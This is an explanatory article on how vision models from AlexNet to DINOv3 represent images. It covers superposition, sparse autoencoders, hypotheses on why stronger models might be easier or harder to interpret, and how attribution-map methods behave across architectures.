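# Comparing what vision models represent, and whether newer models are easier to interpret

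## What is being compared, and with which tools?

A vision model is a neural network that takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and turns it, layer by layer, into an output such as a label, a caption or an outline of every object. Along the way, it computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent, such as whether some of them track fur, wheels or the colour red. Comparing two models means finding out what one represents that the other does not.

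People often confuse two questions: whether vision models are becoming easier to understand as they improve, and whether the tools for looking inside them are improving. With better tools, a researcher in 2026 can say far more about a network from 2014 than anyone could at the time, even though the network is the same.

### The models, 2012 to 2026

The modern line of vision models starts with AlexNet. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained this network to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. It has 60 million parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training sets) and was trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which means most of its layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and record how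 strongly each spot matches. It has five such layers and three ordinary dense ones. The filters shrink from 11×11 in the first layer to 3×3 in the last three convolutional layers (Dive into Deep Learning, *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*).

Networks got deeper over the next few years. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, which has up to 19 layers and uses small 3×3 filters. Three of these filters in a row cover the same area as one 7×7 filter but need 27C² weights instead of 49C², where C is the number of channels. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the 22-layer GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. It has about 6.8 million parameters, a twentieth of VGG's, and later became the favourite model of interpretability researchers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image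 Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reached 152 layers with ResNet, in which each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to its own input.

The vision transformer (ViT) replaces convolution with a design borrowed from language models, treating an image as a sequence of small squares. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) found that ViT trailed ResNets of similar size by a few percentage points when trained on ImageNet alone. With 303 million labelled training images, their largest ViT did better, reaching 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet against 87.54% for a large ResNet trained on the same data. But according to *See More, Match Better* (2026), ConvNeXt, a redesigned convolutional network from 2022, performs as well as ViT or better.

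The models so far are supervised, meaning they learn to predict labels that people supplied. The larger change was in the training signal. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) has one encoder for images and one for text, and training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption. *PoseBench* (2026) reports that CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of image–text pairs from the web. CLIP's softmax loss scores each image's caption relative to all the other captions in the batch. Google's SigLIP (2023) also trains on matching images to captions but, as *Firebolt-VL* (2026) notes, replaces the softmax loss with a sigmoid one, which treats each image–caption pair as a separate yes-or-no classification.

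Meta trains its DINO models without text. In DINOv2 (2023), a "student" network sees a small crop of an image and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on a larger crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student also has to fill in hidden patches of the image. *Predicting Blastocyst Formation in IVF* (2026), which applies DINOv2 to pictures of embryos, gives the training set size as 142 million unlabelled images. DINOv3 (2025) uses 1.689 billion images and a model of 7 billion parameters, from which Meta distilled smaller ones. It also adds Gram anchoring, which *UltraBench 2* (2026) describes as a penalty that keeps the pattern of similarities between patches from decaying over a long training run. CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 are all foundation models, which means that their makers train them on very large datasets without task-specific labels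 and other people reuse them for many tasks.

| Model | Year | Design | Training signal | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | Convolutional, 8 layers | 1,000 ImageNet labels | 60M |
| VGG | 2014 | Convolutional, 16–19 layers | ImageNet labels | 138–144M |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | Convolutional, 22 layers | ImageNet labels | 6.8M |
| ResNet | 2015 | Convolutional with added-back inputs, up to 152 layers | ImageNet labels | 25M (ResNet-50) |
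| ViT | 2020 | Transformer on image patches | Labels, 1.3M to 303M images | 86M–632M |
| CLIP | 2021 | Image encoder plus text encoder | Captions | 304M (image side, Large) |
| ConvNeXt | 2022 | Modernised convolutional | ImageNet labels | 89M (Base) |
| SigLIP | 2023 | Transformer plus text encoder | Captions, sigmoid loss | Several sizes |
| DINOv2 | 2023 | Transformer | Images alone, 142M | Up to 1.1B |
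| DINOv3 | 2025 | Transformer, with distilled ConvNeXt versions | Images alone, 1.689B | Up to 7B |

The Large versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 each have 303 or 304 million parameters, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2026), so a researcher can vary the training signal while holding size nearly constant. But each model was also trained on a different dataset.

In late 2026, the main vision encoders are descendants of CLIP and DINO. SigLIP 2, a 2025 update, is a common image encoder in systems that combine vision with language, and DINOv3 leads on tasks that need an answer for every part of the image, such as outlining objects. *RADIO1D* (2026) describes the two as specialists with little crossover. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired each of 70 encoders with three small language models and scored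 the results on 11 benchmarks. SigLIP 2 came top with two of the language models, and MetaCLIP 2, Meta's descendant of CLIP, came top with the third. With one of the language models, the original CLIP still averaged 49.76, compared with 54.97 for the best encoder. A newer rival, the model in *TIPSv2* (2026), beat DINOv3 on four of six shared tests at the Large size.

Some recent systems have no separate vision encoder, so anyone comparing their visual representations has to look for them inside the language model. Google's Gemma 4 12B, for example, feeds patches of pixels straight into the language model. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measures how much the image helps a model predict text. A Gemma 4 with an encoder gained 0.20 nats (a unit of information) more from the image than the 12B did, though the model with the encoder is also bigger.

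### One photograph, two networks

A 224×224-pixel photograph of a cat beside a bicycle, in front of a brick wall, consists of 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel.

The first layer of the 16-layer VGG has 64 filters. Each one covers a 3×3 square of pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights. At every position, the network multiplies the pixel values by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Each filter produces a 224×224 map of activations, which are high where the image matches the filter and zero where it does not. This map is called a channel. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) follows the usual practice of treating each channel as one unit.

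Later layers do the same to the maps of earlier ones. The network also halves the width and height five times, by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 square. By the last group of convolutions, the photograph has become a 14×14 grid with 512 channels. One of those channels might be active at the lower left, where the bicycle's front wheel is. The representation at this layer is the whole block of about 100,000 numbers (14×14×512). Three dense layers then turn it into 1,000 class scores.

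The Base version of ViT cuts the photograph into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, again in a 14×14 grid. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a patch token, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also places one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patch tokens. The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. First, attention gives every token a weighted mixture of information from all the others. Then a small network processes each token separately, expanding it to 3,072 numbers and shrinking it back to 768. Each step adds its result to the existing token. At the end, a classifier takes the class token as input.

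The representation at a given layer of this transformer is a table of 197 rows and 768 columns. A unit could be one of those columns or one of the 3,072 numbers in the middle of the second step. Zimmermann and colleagues drew their ViT units from these per-token networks, but someone else could reasonably choose differently, which makes it slightly harder to compare a ViT with a VGG.

A bigger difference between convolutional networks and transformers is how far information can move within a layer. A convolutional filter only covers nearby positions, so a position in an early or middle layer still describes roughly the same part of the photograph. Attention can draw on every position, so a token that began as a piece of brick may, a few layers later, carry information about a cat elsewhere in the photograph. Even two transformers with the same layout can use their patch tokens quite differently.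 In SigLIP 2, *RADIO1D* found three tokens that summarised the entire image, while DINOv3's tokens varied smoothly with the objects in the image.

### Why a unit may be the wrong thing to read

A feature is one property of images that the model encodes. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

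A toy case shows how. Suppose a layer has two units and has to keep track of three features. It could give them these activations:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Cat's ear | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Brick | 0 | −1 |

(Negative activations are normal in a transformer's tokens, but not after a VGG layer.) The information is in three directions that happen not to line up with the units, so the photographs that activate unit 2 most are a mixture of wheels and cats, with a cat beside a bicycle near the top. Someone who collects these photographs may well conclude, wrongly, that the unit is meaningless.

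Reading a feature means multiplying each activation by the matching entry in that feature's row and adding the products. A photograph with only a wheel gives activations of (0.87, 0.5). The sum for the wheel direction is 0.87×0.87 + 0.5×0.5, or about 1. The sums for the ear and brick directions are each about −0.5. Ignoring the negative sums leaves only the wheel, which is correct.

Features in this scheme interfere with each other when they occur together. A wheel and an ear together give (0, 1), and each then reads 0.5 instead of 1. All three features together, as in a photograph of a cat and a bicycle against a brick wall, give (0, 0), and none of them can be detected. Superposition therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. Patch tokens help because the wheel, the ear and most of the brick fall in different patches.

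A basis is the set of directions along which someone reads a representation. Interpretability researchers use the word loosely, because the set can contain more directions than the space has dimensions, which a mathematical basis cannot. The choice of basis matters a great deal when comparing models. If one network packs its features into overlapping directions more tightly than another, a comparison of single units can't separate how understandable the features are from how badly the units mix them. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, give this difference in superposition between models as a reason for abandoning units altogether.

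### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody hands the researcher the table of directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover it from the activations. In the notation of Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, let *e* be the vector for one patch token. The TopK version of the SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

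$$\hat{e} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The encoder, $W_{enc}$, produces a long list of numbers called codes, one for each entry in a learned dictionary. TopK keeps the K largest codes and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, $W_{dec}$, holds one direction per dictionary entry and rebuilds the token as a weighted sum of the K corresponding directions. The two *b* terms are learned or fixed offsets. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the reconstruction loss, $\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$, over millions of tokens.

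In the toy layer, an SAE that had found the three directions would reconstruct a lone wheel perfectly with K = 1. For a wheel and an ear together, with the toy rows as both encoder and decoder and no offsets, the squared error is 0.75 with K = 1 and 0.25 with K = 2. A larger K usually makes the reconstruction more accurate but leaves a person with more directions to interpret per patch.

Real dictionaries are much bigger. Colin and colleagues trained theirs on every patch token of about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, with K = 38 and ten features for each dimension of the token. A model with 768-dimensional tokens therefore has 7,680 features, of which at most 38, or about half a per cent, are active on any one patch.

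An SAE's training loss does not measure whether people can understand its features. Chiaburu and colleagues stress that a dictionary can be large, sparse and made of nearly perpendicular directions without any guarantee that anyone can recognise what its entries represent. Researchers therefore need to test whether an SAE feature is also a concept, meaning a feature that a person can name.

### Four kinds of tool

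Attribution maps are heatmaps of how much each region of an image contributed to an output or to a feature's activation. The simplest method in The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* (2021) is to black out one region at a time and measure how far the model's confidence falls.

Researchers use feature visualisation to see *what* a unit or feature responds to. An algorithm starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step until the image activates the chosen unit or feature as strongly as possible. Researchers usually set the result beside real photographs that activate the same unit.

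Concept-based methods identify *which concepts* a model encodes. Some start from a list of human-labelled concepts and search for matching units or directions. Others, such as SAEs, extract directions first and leave naming them until afterwards, so they can find features nobody had thought to list.

Circuit analysis studies how a model computes features from earlier ones. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together do an identifiable job, such as combining wheel and frame detectors into a bicycle detector. Circuit analysis takes the most work of the four methods, and it is the only one that aims to explain how a feature arises.

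### Three meanings of "more interpretable"

A claim that one model is more interpretable than another can mean that people understand its individual features better. The large human experiments measure this. Zimmermann and colleagues showed people example images for a unit and had them pick which of two new images activated the unit more. Colin and colleagues had people click where a feature would be active in a new photograph, or describe the feature in words.

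It can also mean that people can better predict what the whole model will output for a new photograph and when it will be wrong. Good scores on single features don't show this. Colin and colleagues tested between 500 and 1,300 features per model, chosen for their importance to the model's predictions, but a person could understand every one of them without knowing how they combine. Someone who has watched a classifier label ten thousand photographs may also predict its mistakes fairly well without knowing what any unit does.

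"Easier to interpret" can also mean that the tools explain more of the model, for instance that an SAE reconstructs its activations with less error or that known circuits account for more of its output. This measure is the most easily affected by how good the tools are. A larger SAE dictionary usually lowers the reconstruction error on any network, including AlexNet, but that doesn't make AlexNet easier to understand unless people can make sense of the extra features.

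## Why might a better vision model be easier or harder to understand?

For a talk around 2017, Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind feature visualisation, drew a curve of how interpretable models are against how strong they are. Interpretability starts high, drops, climbs to a peak at about human-level performance and then falls again.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) suggests that as models get stronger, they become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand because a person can read their coefficients. Somewhat stronger models need abstractions, which are features that summarise many details, as "dog" covers many arrangements of fur. These models lack the capacity to express the right abstractions, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match. A network too small to represent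 a cat properly might use pointed shapes above something furry, plus the colours of common sofas. A bigger network with features for ears, whiskers and faces would be easier to describe. Olah expected this improvement to continue until roughly human level, after which the abstractions would stay crisp but become alien to people.

Hubinger suspects that the final fall in interpretability only appears because an unaided person is doing the interpreting. With an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person assisted by AI, interpretability might keep rising or level off. The improvement would come from better tools, since the model's features would be just as alien.

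### Olah's examples and doubts

In a comment on the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah later called the curve a vague intuition and asked people not to take it too seriously, though he thought some models follow the pattern.

Olah's examples start with MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. A model with no hidden layer has one weight per pixel for each digit, so anyone can print the weights as ten pictures and see which strokes count towards a 7. Adding one hidden layer makes the model very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks for MNIST or CIFAR (tiny colour photographs) are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet is noticeably easier, with quite a few units that a person can interpret, and InceptionV1 is easier still. Olah stressed that these were impressions and that he had not studied the matter systematically.

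For most of this sequence, the data change along with the models, so we can't separate their effects. The last step, from AlexNet to InceptionV1, is more informative because both models learned from ImageNet and InceptionV1 has about a ninth as many parameters. If Olah's impression is right, neither more parameters nor more varied images can explain that improvement.

It is also hard to say where a given network sits on the curve. The post tentatively places the language model GPT-2 near the bottom of the valley but leaves open where larger models belong. Unless someone fixes the position of the peak in advance, the curve is about as consistent with a rise in interpretability as with a fall.

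Olah offered several other explanations for his examples and suspected a mixture of causes. Models trained on easy datasets may overfit by memorising their training images, and memorised features may be harder to interpret. Later models may also have less superposition. Overfitting may itself increase superposition, because a memorised feature detects a very specific case and so is rarely active, and rarely active features are the easiest to store in superposition. The pattern may also be specific to vision models, or just to the ones he studied.

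### More room for features

Zimmermann and colleagues give the usual argument from superposition. A larger network has more units, so more of its features can have their own unit, and each unit then responds to fewer unrelated things.

But a larger network may also learn more features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions and then recover them. When features were often present together, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

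Widening a layer may not make its units less mixed, because the layer may also pick up features it had dropped for lack of room. Suppose a layer has 500 units and 5,000 features, or ten features per unit. Doubling the width reduces this to five if the number of features stays the same. But if the wider layer also picks up another 5,000 features, there are still ten per unit.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds two phases in a toy model of this kind. Below a critical width, only some features get a direction of appreciable size. Above it, the network represents every feature, and its error falls in inverse proportion to the width. The critical width is larger when some features are more common than others, as they surely are in photographs. Extra width may therefore let a model represent more features over a large range of widths before it reduces the overlap between them.

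A model can also improve while still representing features in superposition. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), networks with strong superposition had lower error than those with weak superposition, and their error fell steadily as they got wider. The paper argues that large language models work in this strong regime. So higher accuracy in a vision model doesn't by itself show that its units have become less mixed.

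If superposition is the main obstacle, wider models might have clearer units, but most of that advantage should disappear once researchers read every model through a good sparse autoencoder. Elhage and colleagues also point out that we should expect features to line up with single units only where the network applies a non-linear function to each number separately. VGG does this to its channels, and a ViT does it to the 3,072 numbers in the middle of a layer, but not to the 768 numbers that represent a token. Someone who read a ViT's tokens one number at a time could therefore find it harder to understand than VGG, even if the two models had the same features.

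Superposition may also be connected to robustness. In the toy models, vulnerability to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes) more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues suggest that networks trained to resist such changes might be more interpretable but represent fewer features. These networks would then be easier to understand partly because they have fewer features.

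### More varied training data

Hilton and colleagues (2020) connect interpretability to the variety of the training data in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained a convolutional network to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges saws and enemies to reach a coin. The game generates each level's layout at random.

They found interpretable features mainly in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where features tracked objects such as coins and saws. The game randomises the arrangement of these objects but takes their drawings from a small fixed set, and the network's lower-level features seemed to be mostly memorised patterns of colour. This led to the diversity hypothesis. It holds that a network will usually develop features people can understand at some level of abstraction, such as textures or whole objects, when its training data vary enough at that level,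 and not otherwise.

Hilton and colleagues reason that people can only interpret features that are fairly general. A network trained on narrow data can do well by memorising, so training doesn't push it towards general features. They are less confident of the converse, that diverse data leads to interpretable features, because diverse data won't produce a feature that is irrelevant to the task.

To test this, they trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged each network's features. On average, the researchers rated 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. The success rate on unseen levels rose from about 63% to 99%.

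The trend is large, but the judgements behind it are shaky. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The two researchers could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues themselves call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

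If it carries over to photographs, models trained on hundreds of millions of varied images should have more interpretable features than models trained on ImageNet. Having many images may not be enough, though. When the researchers gave CoinRun randomly generated graphics, feature visualisation still produced only clouds of colour. They suspect that a network can play the game using simple visual shortcuts whatever the graphics look like. Variety might help only when the training task requires the model to use it.

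### Converging on human concepts

Zimmermann and colleagues give a second reason for optimism. Models trained on larger datasets make decisions more like people's, as measured by error consistency, which is how far a model and a person get the same images right and wrong. These models may also rely on features similar to those people use. That explanation is plausible but far from certain, because a person and a network may both fail on a blurred photograph of a cat for different reasons.

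The natural abstraction hypothesis is a more general version of the idea. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. "Bicycle" leaves out the angle of every spoke, but it still predicts a second wheel behind the first and the word "bicycle" in the caption. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries like this, and a wide range of minds and machines converge on approximately the same ones. If so, vision models should become easier to understand as they improve, because their concepts get closer to the ones people already have.

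A commenter on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) distinguishes the claim that human concepts are among a manageable number of useful abstractions from the stronger claim that they are the only natural ones. Only the stronger claim implies that a better model's features will be the human ones, and differences between cultures count against it. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators track the position of a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars, and they and Western sailors have great difficulty understanding each other's methods.

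Wentworth accepts that different needs call for different abstractions. People on an island near the equator, for example, may never use "snow". But he claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, so two people can't have notions of snow that are arbitrarily close yet different. On this view, a good vision model might lack some human concepts or have extra ones, but it shouldn't be full of the near misses that make up Olah's valley, such as a feature for almost-wheels.

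The hypothesis is difficult to refute with vision models. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical systems with the same goals, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white camera. If only the first had a feature for blue, most people would attribute the difference to the cameras and keep the hypothesis. Someone could explain away almost any strange feature in a network the same way, because a network trained on still photographs lacks the information people get from watching things move and handling them.

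### Features that people can't guess

Colin and colleagues suggest two reasons why better models might be harder to understand. They offer both as possible explanations for the lower scores they measured for foundation models, so those scores alone can't confirm either.

One possible reason a better model would be harder to understand is that capable models develop "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but don't match categories that people use. This is close to the alien end of Olah's curve. A model that serves many tasks may be especially prone to this, because its features need to be useful for all of them and its training doesn't tie them to a list of human labels.

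A better model could also be harder to understand because its features become diffuse, mixing what is in one place with the surrounding scene. This could well improve the model's performance, but it gives a person nothing definite to look at. Attention makes such mixing easy in transformers.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 entries on DINOv2 and looked for the features that matter most for recognising each ImageNet class. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, the top three included an "Elsewhere" feature, which is active across much of the image except on the animal. This feature disappears when the animal is removed, so it isn't a background detector. In a photograph of a cat beside a bicycle, such a feature might be active on the brick wall and the bicycle but not on the cat, and anyone looking at the heatmap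 would probably guess that it detects walls.

The Elsewhere feature is hard to guess, but it isn't really alien, because a short sentence can describe it ("there is a cat, but not here"). Fel and colleagues also found hundreds of features that are active only on DINOv2's register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't belong to any patch. Some of these features respond to motion blur or lighting style, which people can name but couldn't point to in one spot. People should do badly on features like these when asked to click on a location and better when asked to write a description, whereas they should do badly at both tasks for truly alien features.

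### Why small language models are different

Neel Nanda, who works on the interpretability of language models, doubts that Olah's curve applies to language. In the exchange quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he points out that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, while tiny transformers trained on text are fairly easy. One-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones.

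The post's author replied that the curve might hold, because one-layer transformers could be on the first slope with linear regression, and today's large language models could still be in the valley. Nanda thought the curve has a different shape for the two kinds of model.

A reply further down suggests that language models may be easier to interpret than vision models because text arrives as discrete symbols, which lend themselves to clean, logical algorithms. A tiny network trained on modular addition, for example, was very easy to interpret. An image model has to use many parameters to turn continuous pixel values into anything meaningful. Olah's explanation is that language features seem to be much sparser than visual ones, which would make superposition the main obstacle in language but only one of several in vision.

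Another commenter asks whether the vertical axis should show the total amount of a model's ability that people understand. A person might understand all of a tiny transformer and only a tenth of a large one, but that tenth could still include more ability. A curve of the total understood and a curve of the fraction understood could therefore differ in whether they have a valley.

### What each explanation predicts

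| Explanation | Expected in better vision models | Observation that would help to tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer abstractions, then alien ones (Olah's curve) | Easier up to about human level, then harder | A rise followed by a fall, with the peak predicted in advance |
| Less overfitting, more diverse data | Easier when training data are more varied | The same architecture gets easier as variety grows, but only where the task requires using that variety |
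| Less superposition in wider models | Clearer single units, if the number of features grows more slowly than the width | The advantage mostly disappears when sparse autoencoders replace units |
| Human-like decisions rest on human-like features | Easier as errors become more like people's | Error consistency predicts interpretability even among equally accurate models |
| Natural abstractions | Easier, with no fall past human level in the strong version | Models with different designs and training signals converge on the same nameable features |
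| Features outside human categories | Harder | People can neither locate nor describe the features, even with a good basis |
| Features that mix local content with the scene | Harder | People have more trouble locating features than describing them, and do better when activations are concentrated |
| Peculiarities of vision | Depends on the models studied | The pattern is missing in language models, or in other vision models |

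## What do attribution maps show when they are applied to different models?

Two models can label the same photograph "cat" for different reasons, for example if one relies on the cat's ears and the other on the sofa. Attribution maps can reveal this, but a map depends on the attribution method as well as the model. Two maps may differ only because the method works better on one of the models, or look alike only because both trace the outlines in the photograph.

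### How the main methods work

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), whose *Does Explainability Transfer?* compares 13 attribution methods, write $F_c(x)$ for the score that a model gives class $c$ on image $x$. The gradient of this score is a list with one number per pixel value: the rate at which the score changes as that value rises. Gradient times input multiplies each of these numbers by the pixel value itself:

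$$M(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Gradients are misleading when a score has levelled off. Suppose a model's score is the sum of two pixel values, capped at 1. If both pixels are 1, a small change to either leaves the score the same, so both gradients are zero, even though the pixels produced the whole score.

Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, and fading the real image in. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in each pixel:

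$$M(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradients are 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second, so each pixel gets an attribution of 0.5. The two attributions add up to the score of 1.

RISE needs no gradients. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the score each time. A pixel's value is then the average score over the masked images in which that pixel was visible:

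$$M_p = \frac{\sum_i m_{ip}\, F_c(m_i \odot x)}{\sum_i m_{ip}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the $i$-th mask, and $m_{ip}$ is 1 if that mask leaves pixel $p$ visible and 0 if it hides the pixel. When Colin and colleagues ask people where a feature is active, they treat the RISE heatmap as the correct answer.

To see these methods separate two models, take an image of two pixels, both equal to 1. One model computes $2x_1$ and the other $x_1 + x_2$. Both output 2, but the maps differ:

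| Method | Map for $2x_1$ | Map for $x_1 + x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| RISE, each pixel visible half the time | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |

RISE gives the second pixel a value of 1 in the first model, even though that model ignores the pixel. Two equally likely masks leave the second pixel visible. One also shows the first pixel and gives a score of 2, while the other hides it and gives 0, so the average is 1. The average score over all masks is also 1, so only the differences between pixels in a RISE map are meaningful.

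Grad-CAM works on a late layer instead of on pixels. Let $A^k$ be the map of activations for channel $k$ at that layer. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions in the channel to get a weight, adds up the channels using these weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

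If one channel is active on the cat's ears and raises the "cat" score, the ears light up on the map. The map is coarse. In many networks the last layer is a 7×7 grid, so each cell covers a 32×32 block of a 224×224 photograph. On a vision transformer, people arrange the patch tokens back into a grid and treat each column of numbers as a channel.

Attention rollout is only for transformers. At each layer $L$, it takes the attention matrix $A_L$, which records how much each token draws from every other, averaged over the layer's attention heads. It mixes this half and half with the identity matrix $I$, because each token also keeps its old value, and multiplies the layers together:

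$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The map is the class token's row of the final matrix. In a one-layer model where the class token puts 60% of its attention on itself, 30% on a patch of cat and 10% on a patch of wall, the cat patch scores 0.15 and the wall patch 0.05. The formula doesn't use the class score, so the map is the same for "cat" and "bicycle". Attention maps can also have artefacts on background patches, and register tokens reduce these artefacts.

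AttnLRP, another method for transformers, does start from the class score. It passes the score backwards through the network, splitting it among the inputs of each step so that the total stays the same. At each attention layer, half the score goes to the attention weights and half to the values they mix.

### Does the map depend on what the model has learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps from a trained Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, with maps from the same network after they replaced its weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down. If a method explains the trained model, its map should change greatly when the weights are randomized.

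Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. If someone used Guided Backpropagation to compare two models on the same photograph, the maps would mostly reflect the photograph rather than differences between the models.

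For a photograph of a junco, maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the bird's outline after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so features of the photograph remain visible in the map whatever the model does. But the signs of the map's values were scrambled. The rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed, unless the researchers took absolute values first.

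Convolution can produce outlines too. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a plain wall and changes at an edge, so the gradient map looks something like an edge drawing even when the filters are random.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained small networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the training images. Integrated gradients still highlighted the shape of a handwritten digit, and the map could look like a sensible explanation.

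These checks suggest a control for comparing architectures. If a VGG and a ViT produce different maps, one can compute maps for untrained copies of both. If those maps differ just as much, the architecture alone could explain the difference, and the maps are not evidence that the two models learned different things.

### Some methods suit some architectures

Nishankar and colleagues ran their 13 methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The networks included ResNet-50, ViT, Swin, a transformer whose attention stays within local windows, and EfficientViT, which uses a "linear" form of attention that requires less computation. One of their tests, the Pointing Game, measures how often the highest point of the map falls inside a box around the object. A random point does so about 60% of the time, because the objects are large.

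| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – |

Someone comparing ResNet-50 with ViT might conclude from integrated gradients that ViT often ignores the object, but would find almost no difference between the two with Grad-CAM. The ranking of attribution methods also varied across the eight networks, with an average rank correlation of only 0.35 between networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *HiLRP* (2026) reports something similar for ten architectures, with the scores of gradient and masking methods varying by as much as 0.3 between architectures.

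Some of the failures have a plausible mechanical cause. EfficientViT's attention spreads information over the whole image. This makes its last layer much flatter than Swin's, so Grad-CAM peaks in the wrong place. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, divides by a quantity that can approach zero when every token attends to every other, as in ViT.

The Pointing Game is also lenient. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of each map fell inside the object's exact outline, no method exceeded 60% on any network, and Grad-CAM, which had a perfect Pointing Game score on Swin, scored 51%. Even this stricter test works only if the model relies on the object. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, a correct map would highlight the snow and score badly.

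The benchmark also can't fully separate the effects of design and size, because the networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters. The researchers took the absolute value of every map, which discarded the signs. In the randomisation tests, the signs were the part of integrated gradients that depended most clearly on the trained weights.

### Scoring a map against the model's own behaviour

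Deletion and insertion scores require no assumption about where the model should look. Deletion removes pixels in the map's order of importance, most important first, and tracks how quickly the class probability falls. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise quickly. Each score is the area under the probability curve.

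These scores are reasonable for comparing two methods on one model, but poor for comparing models. A model that is 95% confident on the full photograph has more room to gain during insertion than one that is 60% confident, even if both maps rank the pixels perfectly. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) gives an example from vision transformers after pruning, which removes many of the weights. For pruned models retrained by distillation (imitating another model), the insertion advantage over random maps rose by 0.05 with 70% of the weights gone and by 0.03 with 90% gone. But insertion scores divided by each model's confidence fell relative to the original model, so whether pruning seems to make the maps better or worse depends on which formula is used.

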